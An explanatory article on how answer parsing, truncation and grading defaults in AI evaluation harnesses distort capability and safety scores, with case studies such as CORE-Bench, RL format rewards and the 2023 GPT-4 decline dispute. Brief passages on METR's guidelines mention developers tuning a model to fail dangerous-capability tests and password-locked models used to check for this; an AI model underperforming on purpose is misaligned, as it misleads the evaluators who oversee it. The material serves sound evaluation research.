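# When output format errors are misread as alignment or capability failures

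## How a model's output becomes a score

An AI evaluation is a test in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and turns its replies into a number. The tasks and their correct answers form a benchmark. The harness is the software that prompts the model, runs its tools, collects its output and passes it to a grader. Developers quote the scores when they release models, researchers use them to compare training methods, and safety teams use them to judge whether a model refuses dangerous requests or behaves as its makers intended.

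Language models reply in free text, so the harness has to find the answer in the reply before it can be graded. This usually works, but when it fails, a correct answer can count as a mistake, and an empty reply can count as a refusal, meaning an output in which the model declines the request. The score then wrongly indicates a lost ability or a change in safety. An output is unreadable if the software cannot obtain an answer or a label from it.

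Such faults are hard to notice from the score. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, a study of 57 harnesses, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary software tests pass or fail, whereas evaluations produce averages, so a fault may appear only as a small shift in the average. Scoring errors made up 8.3% of the 16,560 problem reports they classified, though this count leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

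### From prompt to average

Take a constructed question: what do eight pencils cost, in dollars, at 50 cents each? The answer key holds "4".

The harness first wraps the question in a prompt, which may include an instruction to end with a line such as "Answer: N". Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Two prompts specify a last line with "Answer:" and a letter, one requires the letter but doesn't fix its place, and one contains only an instruction to think step by step. A parser (the code that searches the reply) built for one of these prompts may find nothing in a reply to another. The wording of the prompt seems to matter little for recent models on simple tests. When Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss with different prompts and sampling settings,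 average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for so few questions.

Next, a set of rules called the chat template turns the conversation into a sequence of tokens (fragments of words) in the exact format the developers used in training. An outdated template gives the model input unlike its training data, which alone may cause a malformed reply.

The model then generates its reply token by token, up to a limit set by the evaluator or the hosting company. *Truncation* happens when the limit cuts the output off before the model has finished. For example, the pencil reply might stop at "eight times 50 cents is", before giving an answer. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond properly, but several hosting companies allowed fewer. Some hosts also returned empty or cut-off replies well short of the limit.

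Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the harness has to separate the two. A message boundary is the point where reasoning, a tool call, a final answer or a turn begins or ends. An *unclear message boundary* can cause the harness to take the answer from the reasoning, for example by recording 50 from the phrase "at 50 cents each". Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, measured how much this can change scores on MMAD, a benchmark about defects in images of industrial parts. The reasoning model they tested, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, repeats the list of options in its reasoning before it chooses one, and MMAD's thirteen scoring scripts search the whole response. Eleven scripts keep the last option letter they find, and two keep the first. The same outputs score 78.4% when the last letter is kept and 68.9% when the first is kept.

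*Extraction* is the step that finds the answer in the model's output. A strict parser accepts only the requested form, while a lenient one looks for the answer anywhere in the output. A *format error* is an output whose form differs from what the software expects, whatever its content. *LLM-judge output parsing*, from the documentation of the medical-image benchmark MedVision, gives the example of a correct measurement inside a LaTeX box. The strict parser counts it as a miss because it reads only the text between answer tags.

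A deviation from the expected format can be as small as a pair of brackets. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, comes with a parser that requires the exact wording "The answer is X." Llama-3.2-11B mostly wrote "The answer is (X)." When Hasan and Lwowski regraded the stored outputs without rerunning the model and accepted both forms, the model's accuracy rose from 44.8% to 74.3%.

An *extraction error* occurs when the output contains the answer but the software extracts the wrong text or none. *LogicSkills* (2026) records a case where the model revised part of its answer midway and the extractor kept the earlier version. That was the only clear failure in a sample of 100, so extraction can be quite reliable, but much depends on the extraction rules. For GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for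 these in order: a number after four hash marks, a boxed number, the phrase "the answer is N", and the last standalone number in the text. If a reply to the pencil question ended "Answer: $4.00 for all 8", none of the first three patterns would match, and the rules would return 8 instead of 4.00.

Suppose extraction correctly yields "$4.00". Normalisation then removes differences that carry no meaning, here the dollar sign and the zeros, so that "$4.00" and "4" count as equal. Without this step, the grader rejects a correct answer. This is a *grading error*, in which the software has extracted the right text but returns the wrong verdict. The Stanford AI Lab describes this mismatch. Human reviewers judged about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions on the HELM leaderboard invalid, and grading issues accounted for 93% of those. Revising GSM8K's flawed questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest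 to second place.

Graders range from exact string matching to a judge, a language model that labels or grades another model's output. Looser matching rejects fewer correct answers but accepts more wrong ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Matching by containment rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones.

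Finally, the harness averages the verdicts, often over several runs, and must also assign a value to outputs that have no verdict. If it scores a rate-limit error from a hosting company as zero, the model's score falls even though the error carries no information about the model. Epoch AI deliberately scored such errors as zero when it compared hosting companies, and the affected hosts' scores fell substantially. For its public results, it normally clears these errors first.

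### The arithmetic of a strict score

Let *p* be the share of outputs that the software can read, and *a* the share of those readable outputs that are right. Out of *N* outputs, *p* × *N* are readable and *a* × *p* × *N* are right. A strict score counts everything else as wrong and divides by *N*:

score = *p* × *a*

Suppose two hypothetical models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and this rate is the same for answers the scoring software can read and answers it can't. The software can read 98% of the first model's answers, which gives a score of 0.98 × 0.80 = 78.4%. It can read 70% of the second model's answers, which gives a score of 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%. The 22.4-point gap is due entirely to formatting.

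Different combinations of readability and accuracy can produce the same score. A model whose answers are always readable and right 56% of the time also scores 56%, but it would need better training in the subject, while the previous model needs a different parser or prompt. Unreadable answers can also reverse rankings. A model that is right 90% of the time and readable 80% of the time scores 72%, below one that is right 75% of the time and readable 99% of the time (74.3%).

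*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case with almost exactly this structure. Ten vision-language models were asked to describe grid-world scenes as structured data, with partial credit for each component. The software could read 30 of Gemini 3 Flash's 144 replies, or 20.8%. Those 30 averaged 0.807, and the overall score was 0.208 × 0.807 = 0.168. A fix to output generation and routing raised the readable share to 99.3% and the overall score to 0.788. Dividing 0.788 by 0.993 gives an average of about 0.79 for the readable replies, close to the earlier 0.807, so the scenes whose replies were unreadable in the first run were hardly more difficult for the model than the others.

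That last step needs checking every time, because *a* describes only the readable outputs. In the same test, a token limit truncated 72 of Kimi K2.5's 144 replies. The model scored 0.210 overall and 0.420 on the 72 complete replies. Harder scenes may well produce longer replies, in which case 0.420 is too high for the full set. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell whether this is the case.

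The share of answers that a parser can read varies widely by model and benchmark. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that parsing failed on 98.7% of questions in ARC Easy, a science benchmark, for EuroLLM 1.7B and on none for EuroLLM 9B. For Llama-3 8B, it failed on 0.1% of questions in ARC Challenge and 25.2% in GPQA. A correction measured on one benchmark therefore does not carry over to another.

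Parsing failures distort scores less when nearly all outputs can be parsed. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) asked models to sort 38,377 scanned documents into sixteen categories. The software failed to parse gpt-oss-20b's output for 9 documents and Mistral 7B's for 2,771, about 7%. Repeating the analysis without the affected documents reversed none of the comparisons.

### Capability, behaviour and alignment

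Evaluators use scores as evidence about a model's capability, behaviour and alignment. Capability is what the model can do, behaviour is what it does by default, and alignment is whether it acts as its developers or users intended.

The French AI safety centre CeSIA's teaching material distinguishes capability evaluations, which show what a model can do when directed, from propensity evaluations, which show what it tends to do. It adds that people often call propensity evaluations "alignment evaluations". That name conflates a model's tendencies with its alignment. A habit of putting the final number in a box, for example, is aligned or misaligned only in relation to some instruction or purpose.

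A model can fail because of a tendency even when it has all the ability it needs. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that can assign staff to tasks optimally but favours one gender or age group, and so assigns them poorly. In the paper's mathematical model, the chance of success rises steadily with capability. For a propensity such as risk aversion, the chance of success peaks within a band and falls on both sides, because both too much and too little caution can ruin a decision.

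There is fairly good evidence that alignment and capability can vary independently. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tested how well 14 models identify what a user wants. On a shopping task that all 14 performed almost equally well, their alignment scores varied nearly threefold. On two harder tasks, only 39% of the variation in alignment between models was independent of capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models use dangerous tools they are given, also found that safety was largely independent of capability.

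A strict accuracy score depends on both whether a model can solve the task and whether it tends to write its answer in the required format, so an unreadable output can lower the score even if the model solved the task. A safety score may count the same formatting failure as misalignment. The difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do also matters for regulation, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised by Georgetown University's CSET, requires providers to examine a model's propensities as a source of risk in addition to its capabilities.

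### What the default label does

Every harness labels unreadable outputs in some way, even if it only marks them as excluded. Each constructed test below has 100 outputs, 30 of them unreadable. If those 30 have ordinary content and only their format is wrong, each label leads to a different mistake.

| Test and readable outputs | Label for the 30 unreadable outputs | Result | Mistaken conclusion |
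|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions: 56 of 70 right | wrong | 56% right | The model lacks the ability |
| Exam questions: 56 of 70 right | dropped | 80% right | Software that needs the set format will get a right answer 80% of the time |
| Harmful requests: 56 of 70 refused | safe | 86% safe | The model resists misuse better than it does |
| Harmful requests: 56 of 70 refused | unsafe | 44% unsafe | Safety training has failed or worn off |
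| Harmless requests: 0 of 70 refused | refusal | 30% refused | The model is overcautious |

Each of these defaults has a rationale or at least a precedent. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, scores refusals, parsing failures and missing outputs as wrong so that no model can raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) showed that the official evaluator of ConditionalQA allows this. In a test file of 285 correct answers, deleting one answer left the score at 1, while replacing it with a wrong one lowered the score to 284/285.

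Dropping unreadable outputs also inflates a model's score when those outputs are real failures. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens and endless repetition among its unparseable replies. It called these genuine faults of the models but excluded them from accuracy. That is hard to justify, because replies that fail through the model's own fault should be counted in the denominator.

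Some graders assign an answer to replies they can't parse. MMAD's standard scorer picks the option whose spelling is most similar to the reply, so it counts "The object is a nail" as "Yes" on a yes-or-no question about a defect. Pixtral-12B scores 65.6% with this method, but 44.4% on the same outputs if unparseable replies are marked wrong. The choice of method doesn't affect the scores of the three models that always give a clean letter. Hasan and Lwowski had people read 110 of the unparseable replies. The models had committed to an option in 23% of them, but the scorer had marked 72% of the 110 correct.

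In safety tests, the common defaults for scoring missing or garbled output can skew results in opposite directions. *UniSAFE* (2026) counts an error message or a missing output as a refusal and includes all refusals in its rate of non-harmful responses, so a server fault could make a model look safer. The judge prompt in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) labels a garbled reply as no refusal unless it clearly declines, which counts against the model when the request is harmful. Errors that make a model look safer probably last longer. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) lists ten defects found during its own study, six of which inflated apparent safety, and observes that a result showing no successful attacks gives nobody a reason to look for a bug.

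## The view that format failures should be corrected out of the score

Evaluators who take this view want a capability score to estimate what a model can do once someone has removed the easy obstacles. Format errors are often very easy to remove, as Hasan and Lwowski's regrading of ScienceQA showed.

The argument is strongest for tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into computer networks, and the model fails most tasks because it writes its commands in the wrong syntax. The developer takes the low score as a sign of safety and releases the model. Anyone who corrects the syntax then has a capable hacking tool. An overestimate would have led the developer to take some unnecessary precautions, whereas the underestimate exposes the public to an ability that nobody knew about.

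METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives three reasons for measuring what a model could do after moderate further work. Someone may modify the model, for example if its developer publishes it or a thief steals it. If many people use it, some of them will try hard to get more out of it. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is harder to do when evaluators try to make the model succeed.

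### METR's elicitation guidelines

Elicitation means drawing out abilities that a model has but may not show by default. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines use two sets of tasks. Evaluators may adjust the model and its software using the development set, and they take the score from the test set.

Evaluators begin by fine-tuning the model (training it further) to follow instructions and use tools. They also give it the best available scaffold (the software that runs it as an agent). At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, run commands and see their output, and manage tasks too long to fit in its context. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, they use the one that scores highest.

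They then run the development tasks and sort the failures that remain.

| Category | Definition | Examples | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, unrelated to underlying ability, and the same fix works for nearly all tasks | Not following simple formatting; ethical refusals; crashes; faulty automatic scoring | Fix the cause and rerun, patch the mistake and continue, or count the run as a success |
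| Real | No obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the skill | Wrong reasoning about a tricky technical concept; trouble using information from earlier in the task | Leave as a failure, after a good-faith attempt to fix it on the development set |
| Trade-off | Easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may do harm on others | Using one tool too often relative to another | Either treat as spurious, or try to fix on the development set and leave what remains |

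The evaluators repeat this sorting and fixing until they have dealt with every spurious failure on the development set. They must also address all other major types of failure, or at least the five most important if new types keep emerging. They run the test set only after that, and then go through its failures one by one.

METR suggests three signs that a failure caused by a model's habits is spurious: an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct the mistake, GPT-4 could learn to recognise it with high accuracy, and it tends to go in one direction. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a spurious habit, but misjudging token use in both directions is a real weakness. A missing answer tag would normally meet all three conditions.

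Running out of tokens is harder to classify. METR counts a wrongly set token limit as a bug, and therefore as a spurious failure, but using up the budget by checking every step is a trade-off. The same distinction matters in the dispute over reasoning models and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

METR adds several checks. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts to confirm that each failure is explained and legitimate. If the total score falls significantly after evaluators exclude or rerun tasks, METR takes this as evidence of gaming. It also suggests testing the procedure on a password-locked model, which is trained to perform worse unless it sees a password. If the elicitation works, the lock should not affect the final score.

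METR's *Resources*, the page that introduces the guidelines, acknowledges that the method can still err in both directions. The result is too low if evaluators misclassify a fixable failure as real or if a fixable limitation never shows up as a specific failure, and too high if they excuse real failures. The work is also labour-intensive. When METR published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation with them or tested whether the categories work as expected, and it described its recommendations as reasoned guesses.

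### The CORE-Bench correction

A case from December 2025 shows how large the corrections can be. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. In its hardest version, the agent receives a paper's code, installs its dependencies, runs it and answers questions about the results. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that runs many models on benchmarks including CORE-Bench under common conditions, had just reported a score of 42% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that a different scaffold did far better and that some of the grading was wrong. After three days of checking, the team announced a score of 95% in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

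Two changes produced this increase. Replacing CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold, with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, raised the score from 42.2% to 77.8%. These were new runs, in which the model worked through the tasks differently. Correcting the grading then raised the score to 95.5% without any change in the model's responses. About two thirds of the increase came from the scaffold and one third from the grading.

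The scaffold did not affect all models alike. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives these scores before any manual correction, each from a single run:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

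Opus 4.1, the older model, scored higher than Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent but far lower with Claude Code. The team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Switching to Claude Code helped three models and apparently hurt one, so it doesn't meet METR's condition that the fix for a spurious failure should work nearly everywhere. Evaluators following METR's procedure would probably have caught the problem anyway, because they choose the best scaffold for the model before sorting failures. An evaluator who used only CORE-Agent would have missed almost half of what Opus 4.5 could do with Claude Code, even as scored by the faulty grader.

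The grading faults affected eight tasks. To decide which answers to accept, the benchmark's makers had run each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, there was no variation from which to calculate a range, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny floating-point rounding error. Other tasks were underspecified, so an agent could interpret the question in a valid way and still fail. The team read Opus 4.5's responses to the eight tasks and judged all of them correct. It removed a ninth task because the paper's code needs a dataset whose web address no longer works.

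These faults had gone largely unnoticed because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new. An agent that can solve a fifth of the eight faulty tasks loses only one or two correct answers to the grader, and these are easy to overlook among dozens of ordinary failures. Once an agent can solve all eight, the grader's errors make up most of its remaining failures. Stronger agents also found correct methods that the makers had not anticipated. The team judged that automatic grading was good enough for about the first 80% of the benchmark, but that the rest needed a human reader.

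The leaderboard gives a corrected score, 95.5%, only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. Comparing it with the uncorrected 62.2% for Sonnet 4.5 would exaggerate the difference between the models.

### Untrained baselines in reinforcement learning

Format errors can also distort a comparison between two versions of the same model if only one has learned the expected format. This is a particular risk in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answers to problems and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn a reward more likely. The program usually looks for the answer in a set place, so the model can earn more rewards either by solving more problems or by putting its answers where the program looks.

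In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, several of which reported large gains from very little training signal. They concluded that most of the papers had underestimated how well the models performed before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly. They listed likely causes, including the answer format, poor parsing, unsuitable sampling settings, low token limits and the lack of worked examples in the prompt. They argued that if training mainly fixes such problems, changing the test settings could achieve the same without training.

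One of the seven papers reported that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model from Alibaba, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised it by 28.8 points. The paper gave the model's score before training as 49.4%, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reported 64.3% for the same model. Prabhu co-wrote both the essay and this study, so the two are not independent.

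Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, subtracts the missing 15 points from every reported gain. The gain from correct rewards falls to about 15 points, the gain from random rewards to about 5, and the gain from rewarding any response with an answer box to roughly zero. The subtraction is only a rough guide, because a better harness might have raised the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues' method has the same weakness. They compared figures from different harnesses, some with worked examples in the prompt and some without, and conceded that the comparison was not entirely fair.

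Hochlehnert and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the trained and untrained models through the same harness. Three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the untrained model's 64.3%. The gains on this benchmark are therefore real, but only about half as large as the 28.8 points above. They also found that improvements on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, mostly did not carry over to the 2025 edition.

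### One paper's gain, step by step

Another of the seven papers contains enough detail to separate format from reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model of the same family. Training on one problem raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, as much as training on 1,209 problems did. The gain could be read as a sign that a single example taught the model to reason, or at least released a great deal of hidden reasoning ability.

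To test this, they trained the model again and gave a reward whenever the software could parse a final answer, whether or not the answer was right. The results for the set of 1,209 problems were:

| Training | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Replies with a boxed answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 60% |
| Reward for any readable answer | 65.0% | 94% |
| Reward for a correct answer | 73.6% | 100% |

Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 37.6 points. A reward that carried no information about correctness raised it by 29.0 points, 77% as much. Training on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail gave nearly the same result, with scores of 65.4% when readable answers were rewarded and 72.8% when correct ones were.

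The timing also suggests that formatting improved first. In the run with the sail problem, the share of boxed answers rose from 59.6% to 97.4% within 60 training steps, and accuracy rose from 36.0% to 69.8%. Over the next 1,800 steps, the share of boxed answers fell slightly while accuracy rose another 4.2 points. The later improvement can't come from boxing more answers, so it may well reflect better reasoning.

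Most of the untrained model's unboxed replies did not contain a correct answer. Wang and colleagues had another model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each reply contained the correct answer anywhere. The judge found a correct answer in 35.8% of replies, practically the same as the strict score. If the unboxed replies had been right as often as the boxed ones, that figure could have been as high as 60%.

The likely reason is that the untrained Qwen model often failed to stop. About 40% of its replies on MATH-500 ended in repetition, which can prevent a final answer from appearing. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from Meta, the figure was about 2%, and its best MATH-500 score rose only 5.6 points after training on the sail problem. A more lenient parser could not have recovered the answers missing from Qwen's replies, so getting them required changing how the model wrote its replies and running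 it again.

Most of the headline gain was available without training, through a better prompt. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a solution written by the model itself into the prompt, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 36.0% to 59.0%. The 7B model's rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached by training on that problem. The choice of example mattered, since the first of Qwen's official examples, used alone, left the smaller model at 34.6%. A worked example can also help a model reason, so some of this improvement may not be due to format.

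### Replies and later evidence

Wang and colleagues in effect accepted the criticism. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, they report that 8.6 points of the rise from 36.0% to 73.6% go beyond format correction. Across six maths benchmarks, they attribute 7.0 points of the 18.1-point average gain to something other than format.

In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team that had reported gains from random rewards agreed that papers report different baselines because they use different prompts, but maintained that its findings held across several prompts. The team also found something that somewhat helps its critics. Without any training, using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as the gain from random rewards.

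*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, sets out three explanations for the random-reward result other than format. The training algorithm may amplify the model's existing habit of reasoning in code-like steps, the model may have seen the test problems before, or strong models in general may improve this way. There is considerable evidence for prior exposure. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The review leaves open which explanation is correct. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) combines prior exposure with format. The official chat template sharply lowers the untrained Qwen model's score, and training mostly restores it to the level without the template.

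Regrading has since shown that some untrained models do give correct answers that the parser misses. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) took four published pairs of 7B models, each an untrained model and its version after reinforcement learning on maths, and tested them on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. Lyu graded the same outputs with parsers copied from public code and with a lenient parser that also accepts an answer stated in the text. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public parsers and 4.0 with the lenient one. The trained models writing their answers in a box accounted for 82% of the gain measured by the public parsers. When language models read a sample of the replies in place of a parser, the figure was 77%.

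In one case, Qwen2.5-7B answered 500 ARC-Challenge questions before and after training. Its measured gain was 30.6 points with a parser that reads only boxed answers and 9.8 points with Lyu's lenient parser. Even 9.8 was probably too high. A public parser that accepts letters in the text recovered some answers that Lyu's had missed, and the gain measured with it was 1.0 point.

These results don't justify subtracting 82% from other published gains. Lyu chose the prompts and the combinations of parser and benchmark, and did not reproduce the evaluations in the original papers. For a 32B model trained by a different method, format accounted for only 2.1% of the gain, because the untrained model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, where both versions of the 7B models mostly used the box, there was almost no format gain with parsers that read only the box.

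### When training rewards only the format

A model's answers may get worse as its formatting improves. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems from GSM8K and asked it to put each final answer between answer tags. The reward depended only on the tags. The share of replies with the correct format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of that drop occurred within the first 20 training steps, when accuracy fell to 0.060.

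The accuracy figure comes from a parser that takes the last number in the reply, so missing tags could not have lowered it. In a check against a language-model judge on 500 replies, the parser found about 91% of the answers the model gave. The experiment used a single run of a very small model and only 50 test problems, so the exact figures may not replicate, but the drop is too large to be ordinary noise.

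Wang and colleagues had seen accuracy rise under a similar reward because their model often failed to reach an answer, and the reward taught it to produce one. The 0.5B model, however, could earn its reward by writing any number between the tags. The training algorithm compares replies to the same problem, so once almost every reply earned the same reward, it had little left to learn from, and nothing protected accuracy. Weighting accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3 avoided the collapse. Format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325.

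Another run rewarded a correct answer wherever it appeared in the reply. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.335, but the share of replies with the requested tags fell from 0.390 to 0.062. A parser that required the tags could have read at most about 6% of the final replies, so accuracy would have appeared to collapse even though it had risen. Both runs support measuring format and accuracy separately, whichever matters more to the evaluator.

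### The risk of excusing too much

The main objection to correcting scores is that an evaluator can excuse the model's own failures. METR lists repetitive behaviour among its spurious failures, and one remedy it permits is to count the run as a success. Counting every unboxed reply from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as correct would give it about 76% on MATH-500, more than it achieved after training. It scored 59.0% when rerun with a worked example in the prompt. Fixing the problem and rerunning the task is therefore much safer than assuming the model would have succeeded, at least when the reply contains no answer.

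METR's safeguards are also better at catching scores that are too low than scores that are too high. The outside reviewer checks whether evaluators were right to let failures stand, but METR does not ask for a review of the failures they excused. This makes sense if the concern is a developer who wants a dangerous model to look weak. But a developer who wants to advertise a capable model could use the same categories to excuse almost any bad result.

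Reviewing only failed runs creates a similar bias, because it can raise a score but never lower it. Graders also pass wrong answers. The CORE-Bench team mentions, for example, that TauBench, another benchmark for agents, counted empty responses as successful. METR tells evaluators to look for such spurious successes but sets a stricter rule for correcting them. It allows a change only if there is a clear bug or the task has become significantly easier for humans.

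Even a well-founded correction may produce a score that doesn't reflect the results a user will get. Someone who runs Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent should expect results closer to 42% than to 78%, and a program that reads only boxed answers can't use a correct answer elsewhere in the text. The dispute over GPT-4's apparent decline in 2023 was partly about whether format failures should count against the model.

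## The view that following the format is part of the job

Software that calls a language model usually passes the reply straight to another program, which works only if the reply has the expected form. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) describes a system that turns doctors' notes into health records and billing codes. Each reply had to be pure JSON, a text format for structured data that doesn't allow comments. Some models wrapped the JSON in a code fence, the markers that chat windows use to display code in a box, and others added text meant to be helpful. The extra text made the reply invalid, however good the medical content was.

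People who hold this view think the score should include format errors. If a prompt asks for code only and the model adds an explanation, the model hasn't done the task. Someone then has to find the fault, write a repair and check it again when the next model comes out. If an evaluator repairs the outputs before grading, the score no longer reflects this work, but the user still has to do it. It also matters little to the user whether the model couldn't follow the format or merely didn't, since the software fails either way.

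METR classifies simple formatting mistakes as spurious failures because it wants to know what a model could do after further work, whereas a company choosing a model wants to know how it will behave in the company's own software. Both are reasonable to measure, but a single score can't do it, and much of the 2023 argument about GPT-4 came from confusing them.

### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within a few months many users complained that it had got worse. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, replied that "we haven't made GPT-4 dumber" (Gizmodo).

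In July, a study seemed to prove the users right. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the models 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and asked for code only. They submitted each reply unchanged to the site's automatic judge and called it "directly executable" if the judge accepted it. Between March and June, the share of directly executable replies fell from 52% to 10% for GPT-4 and from 22% to 2% for GPT-3.5. Gizmodo reported that GPT-4's coding ability had deteriorated.

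In Chen and colleagues' example, the two GPT-4 replies are almost the same. The June version added a few harmless comments and a code fence, which is not valid Python, so the judge rejected the whole reply.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, but developers regularly adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning. In their view, the newer model scored lower because it tried to be more helpful.

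They also wrote that the study had not evaluated whether the code was correct. This seems to be a mistake, because the final version of the paper defines directly executable code as valid Python that passes LeetCode's tests. According to a regrading that someone posted on the study's GitHub page, LeetCode accepted 26 of the 50 original replies from March and 5 of the 50 from June, which exactly match the published 52% and 10%. So the test did check correctness, but a correct program inside a code fence could not pass.

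The same regrading removed the extra text from the June replies, and LeetCode then accepted 35 of them. *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the counts. Durner says in *ChatGPT Getting Dumber* that Simon Boehm fixed the grading script.

Chen and colleagues revised the paper in August 2023. The final version gives both sets of results:

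| Model version | Accepted as submitted | Accepted after removing non-code text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

The June version of GPT-4 wrote 35 correct programs, but 30 of them failed only because of the text around them. Its apparent improvement from 52% to 70% is a difference of nine problems out of 50, which could be chance, but the corrected figures show no sign of a decline. GPT-3.5 already had the problem in March, when extra text caused about half of its correct programs to fail.

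Chen and colleagues accepted that the code had become more correct, but maintained that ignoring the instruction to return code only was "a problematic change in behavior". A shorter version of the study for a NeurIPS 2023 workshop, *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time*, likewise reports more formatting mistakes in code. The regraded figures support this claim, which is much narrower than a claim that coding ability declined.

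They also claimed more broadly that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. The evidence is mixed. In one test, they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, and the share of replies that complied fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but consistently capitalised the first letter. Software that compares text exactly would reject nearly all of these replies, but software that ignores capitals would work as before. The change was more substantial when they told the model not to apologise or mention being an AI. It complied on 74% of sensitive questions in March and 19% in June.

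In another test, it was the March version that broke the format. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside a question-answering agent built with LangChain, a software framework. The agent expected each reply to contain an action in brackets followed by text. In one case, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in another form, so the agent could not parse the output and returned an error. The share of answers that exactly matched the key rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. Chen and colleagues suggest poor prompt stability as one explanation. A developer who switched to the June version might have seen one product break and another start working.

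There was little disagreement about the practical problem. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a change in behaviour can break products built on a model, and that users take little comfort in hearing that the capability still exists. OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months. The software developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all, but still asked how anyone was "meant to build dependable software" on a platform that changes without documentation (Willison 2023). Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that an application can start misbehaving because the model under it has changed.

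### The prime-number result

The most striking figure in the study's first version was a fall in GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4%. That figure had a different flaw, because all 500 numbers in the test were prime and the right answer was always yes.

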